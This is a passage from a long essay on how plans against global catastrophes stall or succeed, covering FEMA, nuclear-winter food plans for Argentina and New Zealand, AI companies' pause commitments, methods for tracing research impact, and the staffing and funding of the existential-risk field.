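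FEMA has changed a good deal since 2022. In May 2026, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that it had lost more than 5,000 employees since January 2025 and that nearly half of its 38 top posts were vacant. In CBS News' *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"* (2026), Fenton, then the acting administrator, said that just over 30% of the disaster workforce was ready to deploy and that this was within the normal range. He acknowledged that government shutdowns totalling more than 100 days that year had left the agency catching up. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since reviewed the staffing changes and suggested that Congress consider legal requirements for major workforce decisions at FEMA.

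The agency is also trying to do less. A council appointed by President Trump recommended reforms to be phased in over two to three years, according to the Congressional Research Service. Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'* (2026), a hostile article that relies on reporting by Politico, quotes Cameron Hamilton, by then FEMA's administrator, telling state officials to build up their own reserves so that recovery needn't wait for a federal declaration. It also cites a FEMA report that found state disaster agencies "typically understaffed and underfunded". Whether or not handing ordinary floods to the states is good policy, it removes staff and experience from the federal government, which, under the 2022 law's assumptions, would be the only level of government still working after a catastrophe that disabled the states.

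The law therefore produced a serious study, late, and then seems to have stalled at the strategy.

### Growing food with little sun

Unlike Congress, researchers who plan for a loss of sunlight usually write the emergency plan themselves, then look for a government to take responsibility for it. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group, did this for Argentina in April 2023 with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

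*Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear* (Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues, 2024) models a nuclear war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, which is at the severe end of the scenarios researchers use. If Argentina carried on as usual, its net food production would be about 1,500 kilocalories per person per day, low enough to cause famine. With adaptations, it would be between 7,800 and 14,000, three to six times what the population needs.

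If those figures are right, Argentina could feed its own population of about 46 million and another 90 to 230 million people elsewhere, or two to five for each Argentine. That is far fewer than the population of Latin America, but other countries would still grow some food, so the claim that Argentina could help prevent famine across the region isn't absurd.

Most of the difference comes from decisions about what to grow and who or what eats it. IICA's *Resilient food solutions to avoid mass starvation during a nuclear winter*, a summary from an inter-American agricultural institute, lists the measures in the model:

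- feeding people with crops that now go to livestock and biofuel
- rationing
- moving crops to places where they would still grow
- building simple greenhouses
- farming algae

Without such measures, gross production could fall to 30% of its present level. The high figures depend on farmers and officials acting quickly. Someone has to tell farmers to plant a different crop before the planting season and decide that cattle will go without grain, while the shops may still be full. If a plan lists measures but has no agreed trigger for starting them, a whole harvest could be lost while people argue about whether to act.

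IICA's *Food security in Argentina in the event of an abrupt reduction* makes eight main recommendations to the government, divided between supply and communication on one side and production and the redirection of food on the other. They include plans for water and rationing, as well as keeping trade open. Argentina's surplus could feed the region only if the government allowed its export, which would be politically hard, since Argentina was one of the countries that restricted food exports in 2022.

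The proposal suited Argentina's national disaster risk system, which had been created by law and had its own national plan. The foreword to Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* (2023) welcomes the proposal in the context of that system and acknowledges that the national plan didn't cover a loss of sunlight. It also invites the group to register as a civil society organisation and join the system's advisory council.

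That was a good reception for this kind of work, but an advisory council can't order a ministry to write a rationing plan. The report recommended an interdepartmental working group and named offices responsible for security, military help in emergencies and agriculture. The work would need all of them, so each could reasonably wait for another to begin. In December 2023 a new president, Javier Milei, took office and roughly halved the number of ministries, which probably made coordination harder. Argentina does not seem to have published an emergency plan for a loss of sunlight since.

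Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, credited for feedback in a forum summary of the Argentine report, have done similar work on New Zealand. Wilson, Prickett and Boyd (2023) calculated in *Food security during nuclear winter* that New Zealand's food exports could supply 3.9 times the dietary energy its people now eat. In their worst scenario, with 150 million tonnes of soot, yields fall by 61%. Reducing 3.9 by 61% gives about 1.5, so the exports alone would still be more than enough for the country's population.

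The same group got a less reassuring result in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production* (Wilson, Payne and Boyd, 2023), which counted only crops that tolerate frost. Current production of these crops would fall 26% short of feeding New Zealand's population even without a nuclear winter, and 71% short in the severe one. The two results are compatible because much of the country's exported food energy is in dairy products, so the more reassuring one depends on tankers still collecting milk and factories still drying it.

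New Zealand has imported all its refined fuel since its only refinery closed in 2022. Boyd and Wilson have therefore proposed growing oilseed crops for biodiesel to keep farm machinery running. They have also proposed growing more frost-resistant crops and planning nationally for catastrophes that cut off trade. In January 2025 the government began requiring fuel companies to hold minimum stocks, including about three weeks' supply of diesel. These stocks would help if a tanker were delayed, but would do little in a nuclear winter that lasted for years. There is no public sign that New Zealand has adopted a national food plan for a nuclear winter.

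In both countries, the researchers got as far as a proposal with costs, or at least calculations, but no official was responsible for finishing it. ALLFED seems to have drawn a similar conclusion from its own experience. In 2024 it set up a policy team whose work includes choosing which countries to help with response plans and finding out who could act on the plans there.

### Promises by AI companies

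Unlike Argentina, an AI company that adopts a safety policy can easily find someone to take responsibility for it, and it can pay for the staff. The difficulty is acting on the policy's trigger, because the company could lose its place in the market by doing so.

METR (then called ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the usual design in *Responsible Scaling Policies* in September 2023. A developer would state which capabilities its existing safeguards couldn't handle, how it would test for them, and what protections it would need before going further. If a model reached the limit before the protections were ready, the developer would pause. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the developer was following its policy, and wanted no rushed or secretive changes to that policy.

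Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, with METR's help. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models would need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies on severe risks.

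An if-then commitment has worked as intended at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. It therefore applied its third level of safeguards as a precaution, with stronger protection against theft and dangerous requests. The safeguards were ready and the release went ahead, so the commitment was much easier to keep than it would have been if Anthropic had needed to pause.

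OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Meanwhile, legislators were turning parts of these policies into law. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they define themselves.

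California's SB 53, which is separate from the auditing law SB 813, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a promise to pause can be enforced while it is in the framework, but the law doesn't require a company to make one or keep it there.

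Anthropic removed its promise on 24 February 2026. The third version of its policy relies on regular risk reports and public roadmaps for safety work. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

Explaining the decision, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models, and that it no longer made sense for one company to make promises alone while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act and that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards by itself.

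Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, had seen a draft and told *Time* that the change was understandable. But he took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing the risks weren't keeping up with the models, and he feared that danger could now increase gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

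The argument depends partly on what a pause by one company would achieve. If customers and researchers moved to a less careful rival, the world might be no safer, and Anthropic would have less influence over the industry. But everyone knew in 2023 that there would be rivals. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and a company that will pause only with a comfortable lead is promising to do so only when it is least expensive.

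A better argument for the change is that tests for dangerous capabilities often give unclear results, and a company that must stop if a model crosses a line has a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't. Without that pressure, its staff may write more honest risk reports. This is plausible, but a candid report protects people only if its readers can act on it, and under the new policy the decision about what to do is mostly Anthropic's.

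The change did meet one of METR's original conditions, since Anthropic announced it publicly and gave reasons. Anthropic preserved review and accountability better than the measure they were meant to protect.

### How an observer could tell

Nobody in these cases had to announce that a measure had failed, so an observer has to look for smaller signs, most of which appear well before a disaster.

The easiest sign to check is whether a measure gives someone a deadline. Homeland Security had a deadline for its assessment and delivered it about ten months late. The annex had no deadline and apparently has not been published. Argentina's ministries had no legal duty to use the food plan. Readers of a new law or plan can check each "shall" for a date, a responsible post-holder and the event from which the deadline is counted. If nobody is required to make that event happen, the duty is close to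 optional.

When an agency stops preparing for a catastrophe, its staffing usually changes before its policy does. It rarely repeals the plan, but it may leave the planning post empty, or assign the planners to this year's floods and not get them back. More urgent work is a good reason to postpone an exercise once, as FEMA did in 2020. If no one sets a new date, probably no one is responsible for the plan any more, even if it is still on the agency's website.

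Another recurring cause is that whoever must act also stands to lose by acting. A company that pauses loses customers, and a president who keeps food exports open in a famine may lose office. Both can find reasons to say it isn't yet time to act. The warning signs are exceptions that depend on what rivals do, and thresholds that change shortly before someone would have to act on them. A changed threshold may still be an improvement if the old one measured the wrong thing. One useful test is whether the company would have accepted the new wording a year earlier, before it affected any pending decision.

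Plans also fail because they depend on supplies or institutions that may themselves fail. New Zealand's food surplus depends on diesel, and FEMA's evacuation planning depends on working state governments. An exercise should reveal these dependencies, but only if its designers take away what the plan relies on. If a plan assumes that telephones are down, an exercise in which participants use them doesn't test that plan.

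Governments have fair reasons to keep the details of some emergency plans secret, which makes all of this harder to judge. They could still publish the date of the last exercise, the number of faults it found and how many have since been repaired. An enemy would learn very little from this, and a legislature could see whether the number of unrepaired faults was falling.

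## Judging whether the work made a difference

Suppose the ministry in the grain example fills its warehouses, rehearses the distribution and repairs the faults it finds, and twenty years then pass without a great eruption. Those quiet years are hardly any evidence that the lawyer's research did any good. An eruption would show whether the reserve worked, but not whether her research was the reason it existed. The farmers' union and the national security adviser had also asked for a larger reserve, so the cabinet might have approved one without her.

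Most work on existential risk has both problems, but an evaluator can still make progress by checking output, uptake, delivery and risk reduction separately.

| | In the grain example | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The lawyer writes a memo on the supplier's export law | The memo |
| Uptake | The cabinet uses the memo and approves the reserve | Minutes, drafts, citations, interviews |
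| Delivery | The warehouses hold six months' wheat | Stock counts, accounts, exercises |
| Reduction in risk | Fewer people would starve after an eruption | Models and expert judgement |

The evidence gets weaker as the results get more important, and success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues wrote CSER's *Written evidence (RSK0063)* for a House of Lords committee on how Britain prepares for extreme risks. According to CSER, the committee's report cited the centre's evidence and SJ Beard's advice that work on future risks should be "open to challenge". In 2023 the government promised to invite outside experts to challenge its national risk assessment. Sam Hilton, who posts online as weeatquince, used to run the office of a parliamentary group on future generations. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal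 retrospective* (2025), he reports finding no evidence that officials had kept the promise, though they may have done so in private.

Such gaps are common. Hilton's earlier *APPG on Future Generations impact report* (2020) cites Benton and Russell's finding that governments implement about 40% of select committees' recommendations.

Organisations tend to report what they can count. In *Can an integrated science of global risk safeguard humanity’s long-term future?*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation lists academic papers, policy reports, two books and media work as the expected outputs of its grant to CSER. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, wrote that the think tank's account of 2025 covered mainly its outputs and their immediate effects. He promised a system for tracking later effects, with results in 2026.

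### Papers or people

Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, argued that written products are a poor measure of research's value. He described research as creating assets that later help someone, such as a diplomat or a chief executive, make an important decision well. In the product model, the main asset is a written answer to a specific question. Vaccine research fits this model because its value comes mostly from a usable vaccine. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from researchers becoming more competent, gaining authority and connections, and training junior colleagues who go on to useful posts. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written product. He thought the product mattered more in AI safety research, but still accounted for less than half of the value.

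In his best argument, Dafoe predicts that any plan for international control of AI written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, because too much depends on details that nobody can foresee. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see why the world would need to control them. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, US-Soviet bargaining, the rules of the new United Nations and the quirks of a few officials. Dafoe concludes that experts should build up their knowledge and their access to decision-makers, so that they can make a plan when the time comes.

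The field-building model also gives researchers a convenient excuse. If nobody uses a paper, its author can say that he learned a lot from writing it and met some useful people, which is hard to disprove. Dafoe's own view leaves less room for this excuse, because he thinks that aiming for good research products may still be the best way to build a field, and that the product model fits better once a problem becomes urgent and needs a written solution. Some of AI governance has reached that point since 2020, now that legislatures are writing rules for auditors.

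Claims about field-building can also be checked. Someone who says that a project built expertise should be able to name the people who gained it, say what they can do now that they couldn't before, and show that a decision-maker later asked for their help.

In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke extends the field-building argument to policy work, which builds skill and credibility even when nobody is sure that the policy is good. The argument is riskier for policy work than for research because a government might adopt the doubtful policy, whereas an unused paper only wastes time.

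### Indicators of influence

Rios Rojas and colleagues' indicators of policy impact include learning a new skill, getting a topic onto a technology company's agenda and creating a bill in Parliament. They also list indicators from a Cambridge guide, such as citations in government reports, changes in public understanding, work with campaign groups and better public services. These indicators cover field-building (learning a skill), uptake (a citation) and delivery (a better public service), but none measures a reduction in risk.

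Their checklist for evaluating an engagement afterwards is more demanding. It covers whether the researcher has checked on progress in the past six months, and what would have happened without the engagement. It also includes asking officials for their "action notes", which list what they agreed to do after a meeting. These are good evidence because officials write them at the time and for their own use. Rios Rojas and colleagues admit that researchers sometimes find it difficult to track their impact or claim credit. They recommend adding a column for the final outcome to CSER's spreadsheet of engagements, so the centre apparently hadn't been consistently recording how its engagements ended.

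Universities have a reason to make strong claims about the influence of their research, because the British government's assessment of research covers effects outside academia. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the 2021 assessment, lists 12 sources to corroborate CSER's influence, six of which are testimonials. One of these supports the claim that OpenAI delayed publishing some results in 2019 in line with a recommendation from CSER, but it comes from someone at the Partnership on AI, not from OpenAI.

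### Tracing a contribution

Contribution tracing is a stricter test, in which the evaluator looks for evidence that would be unlikely if the research had played no part. In *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (2020), Barbara Befani works through an example in which one organisation claims to have influenced another's strategy.

The evaluator begins by making the claim narrow enough to test. "We influenced the ministry" becomes "officials used this report to write that section of the strategy". She then writes down rival explanations, such as a similar report from another think tank. For each piece of evidence, she estimates how likely it would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule turns these estimates into a new level of confidence:

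Confidence after finding the evidence = *c* × *t* / (*c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

Here *c* is the evaluator's confidence beforehand, *t* is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and *f* is the chance of finding it if the claim is false. The table uses Befani's estimates of *t* and *f*, with *c* set to 50%.

| Evidence | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
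|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly similar content | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Large amounts of identical text | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Confidential drafts shared in advance | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |

Similarity between a policy's content and a paper's is weak evidence that the paper influenced the policy, but a lack of similarity seriously weakens that claim. Identical wording is strong evidence of influence. Its absence weakens the claim only moderately, because officials often rewrite what they borrow.

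There is a testable claim about Hilton's former group, the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, an informal group of British parliamentarians with no official powers. Its origins are easy to trace. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* recommended such a group, the paper's lead author then helped set it up, and CSER supported it.

The influence of the APPG for Future Generations on the government is harder to establish. In March 2021 ministers committed to "review our approach to risk assessment". Brian and Hilton (2021) wrote in *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* that this was likely a result of a paper on risk management by the group's staff. Read narrowly, the claim is that officials used the paper when drafting the commitment.

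Senior civil servants from the Cabinet Office attended the launch of the staff's paper in February 2021. The claim therefore passes a basic test, since the right department had the paper before the commitment appeared, though only by about a month. The paper and the commitment also broadly agree. But after a year of Covid-19, a government might well have reviewed its risk assessment without prompting. If the chance of such agreement without the paper was 90%, rather than Befani's 50%, finding it raises an evaluator's confidence in the claim only from 50% to 51%. An email from the official who drafted the commitment would be much better evidence.

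Later changes fit the paper more closely. weeatquince reported that by December 2025 the government seemed to rely less on "reasonable worst-case scenarios" and looked at some risks over five years instead of two. The paper had raised both points, but other organisations, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had worked to get recommendations adopted in the meantime. The changes are therefore better evidence of several groups' combined influence than of this paper's influence.

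Hilton's review is unusual because he reassessed his own successes years later and lowered some of their ratings. He rates the importance of each success and gives it two percentages. The first, attribution, is the organisation's share of the outside work behind a change, so the shares of all the organisations add up to 100%. The second, the counterfactual score, is the chance that the change wouldn't have happened without the organisation. For the risk assessment review and the Lords committee together, he lowered the importance from high to medium and put attribution at 50% and the counterfactual score at 67%. For a Scottish plan to appoint a future generations commissioner, he lowered the importance from medium to low and attribution from 95% to 45%, but left the counterfactual score at 95%.

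Counterfactual scores are easy to misuse. If ten organisations each take a necessary step, each can claim 100% of the credit, and a donor who adds up their claims will count one change ten times. The cost per success also depends on what counts as a success. In 2021 Brian and Hilton reported one key policy win for roughly every £35,000 spent, but one of those wins was the Scottish plan, which had made minimal progress by the end of 2025.

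Accounts of the Lords committee's origins vary too. In 2020 weeatquince wrote that the group, working with Lord Rees and 16 other members, had led the Lords to set up the committee. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, credits the group with supporting Lord Rees's call for it. Giving What We Can, which also advises donors, says the group "created" it. An evaluator who started from Giving What We Can's version would be testing a much bigger claim than weeatquince's original one.

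IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* explains that contribution tracing can show how and why a cause produced an effect, but can't estimate the net effect. Evaluators can also fool themselves, for instance by investigating a ministry's links with their client more thoroughly than its links with other think tanks. Rick Davies, in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, recommends the method but worries that lay readers won't follow it and will have to trust the evaluator. He also asks what happens to the claims that fail. If organisations publish only the ones that pass, their record will look better than it is.

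### Estimating the effect on risk

Any figure for a reduction in existential risk has to be calculated. To take invented figures, suppose a research project raises the chance that a government adopts a measure from 10% to 12%. Suppose also that governments carry out half of the measures they adopt, and that a working measure cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1.5%.

(12% − 10%) × 50% × (2% − 1.5%) = 0.005 percentage points

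That is one chance in 20,000. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the project would save 400,000 lives on average. This estimate is only as reliable as its inputs, though such calculations understandably appeal to funders. The next table changes one input at a time, again over invented ranges.

| Input | Range | Expected reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
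| Rise in the chance of adoption | 0.1 to 4 points | 0.00025 to 0.01 |
| Share of adopted measures carried out | 25% to 75% | 0.0025 to 0.0075 |
| Cut in risk from a working measure | 0.1 to 0.8 points | 0.001 to 0.008 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from how much the research raised the chance of adoption, because the highest estimate is 40 times the lowest. For the cut in risk, the highest estimate is only eight times the lowest, which is close to the gap between experts and superforecasters over the nuclear communications network. The rise in the chance of adoption is also a small difference between two probabilities that nobody can observe. If the chance without the research was really 11% instead of 10%, the benefit halves, and no evaluator could detect that difference.

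Suppose the measure can also backfire when a government carries it out, raising the risk from 2% to 3%. Success lowers the risk by half a percentage point and a backfire raises it by a full point, so the project does harm on average if the chance of backfiring is more than one in three. If that chance is 20%, the project reduces the risk by an expected 0.002 percentage points, but if it is 40%, the project increases the risk by an expected 0.001 points. In the 40% case, more persuasive research would do more harm, yet an evaluator who looked only at uptake would rate it more highly.

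### How the work can do harm

Work in this field can do harm by entrenching a poor rule. *Position* (2024), a paper on the shortage of technical tools and expertise in AI governance, warns that badly designed requirements to register AI systems, disclose information or get approval before sale could burden researchers and shut out smaller companies without making products safe. The large companies that benefit would then have a reason to defend the rule.

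Research can also draw attention to dangerous information. If a researcher surveys laboratories' security and publishes a list of the weakest ones, the list would help regulators but also anyone looking for an easy target. She should probably give the names only to the regulator and publish the proportion that failed, although this leaves outsiders with less evidence for judging her work. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, CSER and its partners at Oxford suggested assessing the risks of some research before publication. The same precaution makes sense for policy papers about weaknesses that nobody has fixed.

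Careless advocates can also discredit the cause. Rios Rojas and colleagues note that officials often like numbers, but warn of a backlash if they misunderstand them. They advise researchers to say plainly when a figure is an estimate. A minister who repeats an expert's guess in parliament as if it were a measurement may look foolish when a journalist asks where it came from. He may then refuse to see the next researcher, even one who works on a different risk and has better evidence.

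### Holding back and going ahead

These harms give researchers a reason for restraint, particularly because they fall mostly on other people. A researcher who gets a bad rule adopted can still list it as policy impact. The risk of harm also grows with the number of groups privately considering the same doubtful proposal, because the most optimistic one can put it forward even if all the others decide against it. A group that is alone in favour should therefore ask the others why they held back.

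Delay has drawbacks too. Clarke argues in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* that people should start learning how to develop policy before "crunch time", the period when the most important decisions about AI are made. Political opportunities also pass. Hilton's group asked for the Lords committee in 2020, when Covid-19 had made risk management an urgent subject. Brian and Hilton advise others to pursue changes that will happen if someone pushes for them, but they add that there is no benefit in pushing for something that would happen anyway. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice.

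A last set of invented figures compares acting now with waiting a year for more research. The measure is the one with a 20% chance of backfiring, and the danger is spread evenly over 20 years. If a government carries out the measure now, it cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points on average. Waiting a year loses a twentieth of the benefit, but if research in that year lowers the chance of backfiring to 15%, the expected cut rises to about 0.26 points. Waiting is then better, as long as the government is still interested. If there is only an even chance of that, the expected cut falls to 0.13 points, and acting at once is better.

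Researchers can avoid some of this dilemma by studying a measure before a crisis makes it popular. If Dafoe is right, a draft written in advance will need many changes, but its author will know better which changes are dangerous. She can also include an expiry date, so that officials have to decide again once they have seen how the measure works.

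## Who does the work, who pays and who is missing

Whether the lawyer in the grain example can spend months on such a draft depends on who employs her. A university might let her study a danger for two years before any minister asked about it, but a campaign group would want something it could use before the next election.

### Where the researchers work

Researchers at CSER, a university centre at Cambridge, can choose questions that take a long time to answer and reach conclusions without a client to satisfy. Their academic posts also give them some standing with parliamentary committees. But universities mostly reward publications, so a researcher who spends a year getting one clause into a regulation may have little to show a promotion panel. A centre also needs its university's consent to hire anyone, however much money it has raised.

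GovAI, an independent think tank, began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a separate nonprofit in 2021. It can concentrate on one technology and hire a lawyer as soon as it has the money, but it depends on donors to renew their grants. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance works in Geneva, close to the UN agencies. In 2023 it collaborated with CSER on a briefing note for the UN disaster-risk office about hazards that could become global catastrophes, and Sundaram and Mani prepared their review to inform that note. A think tank can put such a document in front of diplomats, but it can't commit any country to act on it. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales has the language and contacts to work with Latin American ministries, but its Argentine food plan showed that it can't make them act.

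Officials in government units have powers that researchers elsewhere lack. Those at the European AI Office help to enforce the EU's AI Act, and those at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test a company's models if the company cooperates. But officials can rarely criticise their own government in public, and the government can change what they work on. The US AI Safety Institute, for example, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

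Policy staff inside AI companies may learn about a new model months before any regulator does and can draft the rules that their colleagues will follow, but they are also the easiest to overrule. According to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), in February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose job was to make sure the company's work benefited humanity.

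Advocacy groups such as Pause AI and ControlAI can say exactly what they want and ask voters to demand it. But officials will read their research more sceptically, because they know its recommendations in advance.

### Two changes in 2024

Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, 19 years after it was founded. By the institute's account, the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, then decided in 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. A lack of donors doesn't seem to have been the cause, since Cremer and Kemp report in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that Open Philanthropy alone had given the institute more than $14 million.

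FHI's closure mattered because there were few places like it. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found that many of the most prolific authors worked at four organisations: FHI, CSER, ALLFED and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. Only FHI and CSER belonged to universities. Some of FHI's work continues elsewhere, since GovAI had already left and former staff took their projects with them. But Nick Bostrom had several years at Oxford to work out what the questions should be, and few of the former staff's new employers can offer a philosopher that much time.

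MIRI changed direction at about the same time. Since 2000 it had worked on technical AI safety and on attracting people to the subject. Barnett and Scher explain that it began to focus on policy and communications in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. It feared that developers would build smarter-than-human AI before anyone had solved the main safety problems, and that governments and the public were unprepared. People who move from technical research to policy bring knowledge that officials need. MIRI also brought a firm conclusion about what governments should do, which makes it a different kind of organisation from the one Oxford had closed.

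### Counting the people

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated in September 2025 that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, compared with estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. For the 2025 figures, McAleese searched for organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on AI safety. He found 70 technical organisations, a few of them now closed, and 45 non-technical ones.

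An exponential curve fitted the technical series best, with staff growing by 21% a year, enough to double the total about every three and a half years. A straight line fitted the non-technical series well between 2010 and 2025, although growth sped up around 2023. This seems inconsistent with a rise from 100 to 500 in three years, but the 2022 estimate was probably too low. Organisations that McAleese dates to 2022 or earlier account for 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs on his list. Unless those organisations have nearly tripled in size since 2022, he missed many staff who were already working there.

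The new organisations account for the other 195 FTEs, and 85 of those are in three government bodies. The table groups the whole list by type of employer. The advocacy label is McAleese's, and the rest of the grouping is approximate.

| Type of employer | Examples | Non-technical FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and other bodies | GovAI (40), Simon Institute (10) | 252 | 52% |
| Western government units | European AI Office (50), UK AISI (25) | 85 | 17% |
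| Advocacy groups | Pause AI (20), MIRI (5) | 79 | 16% |
| University centres | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25), CSER (3) | 53 | 11% |
| AI companies | OpenAI (10), Google DeepMind (10) | 20 | 4% |

CSER has only three because McAleese's list covers only AI. Anthropic isn't among the companies, and when readers asked McAleese why he had included some developers and not others, he agreed to add more.

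Several readers thought McAleese had undercounted. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do the same work without using the label. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, while McAleese had listed 10, and said many Chinese groups were missing. Another reader said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 on the list.

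There are errors in the other direction too. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre, also at Cambridge, thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on the risks of very powerful AI, since the centre also studies ethics and the humanities. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one entry and 40 in the other, and it includes FHI, which was run by a philosopher and did a good deal of non-technical work. The totals show that hundreds of people do each kind of work, but they are too rough to show which kind employs more.

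Counts of safety staff depend heavily on what is counted as safety work. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tallied safety staff at AI companies and, according to the website Mentat, found that they made up 3.4% of employees. She counted about 200 people at OpenAI, whereas McAleese had counted 25 there, technical and non-technical together. OpenAI may have hired some in the meantime, but an eightfold difference in six months is more likely to come from what each of them counted. Mentat points out that Olson didn't define safety work, and that research on a model's goals, moderation of harmful content and policy are different jobs. Her tally also covers only companies, so it can't update McAleese's.

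### Counting the papers

Outside AI, publications are the easiest thing to count. Sundaram and Mani searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, up to 2024 and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". A second database, Web of Science, had 244 and 76. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed to 64.8% of the literature and those in other European countries to 38.8%. Southern and south-eastern Asia had 3.6%, South America 3.4% and Africa 1.1%. The shares add up to more than 100%, probably because authors in different regions write papers together.

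Sundaram and Mani call their analysis crude. The field's terms are recent, and people also use "existential risk" for threats to a single industry. Searching for risks to all humanity brings in a large theological literature about the apocalypse. Much of the field's output appears in think-tank reports, online forums and privately shared documents that academic databases don't cover. Sundaram and Mani also searched only in English, so some of the imbalance between countries comes from the search itself. A hydrologist in Bangladesh who studies how floods could ruin several harvests at once is doing relevant work, but it won't appear in the results unless she uses the field's vocabulary.

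Institutions are just as hard to count. Sundaram and Mani write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, but their appendix lists university centres in Kyoto and Beijing as mainly dedicated to the subject. McAleese lists four Chinese organisations with a total of 35 non-technical FTEs. Little research from outside the West appears in the English-language literature, but more exists than that literature suggests.

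Jehn and colleagues made a more thorough count. They searched OpenAlex, an open database, for either term, including the full text where they could, and found 3,437 documents. They then used software to group papers with similar reference lists, since papers that cite the same works are probably about similar things. After they discarded irrelevant groups, such as papers about the risks of an illness to a patient, ten remained. Five were about particular dangers or their consequences: AI, pandemics, climate change, new biotechnology, and how to keep people fed after a catastrophe. Three covered governance, general ways to manage and reduce risk, and how people reason about risk. The last two contained the field's founding texts and writing on transhumanism.

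The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the largest subject, with climate change a close second. Governance made up a shrinking share as other subjects grew, but the number of people working on it may not have fallen, since a team that drafts a regulation may never publish a paper. Nuclear war didn't form a separate group, even though scientists have warned about it since 1945. Much of the research on it probably appears under other headings, because arms control specialists had their own journals and terms long before Bostrom introduced his terminology.

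About 60% of publications came from the United States and Britain. Software that estimates gender from first names classified about 75% of authors as male, and 85% in food security. None of the ten most prolific authors was a woman. Jehn and colleagues, several of whom work at ALLFED and CSER and have first-hand experience of the problem, recommend new conferences and perhaps new journals, and want the field to give diversity a higher priority.

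### Who pays

Private donors paid for much of the field's early growth, and a lot of their money came from technology companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna founded Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune in software, co-founded CSER. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, later supported the institute's $25 million programme on AI safety.

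Cremer and Kemp calculated that, as of December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, some of it unrelated to existential risk. AI received nearly 60% of that total. A single $55 million grant set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington.

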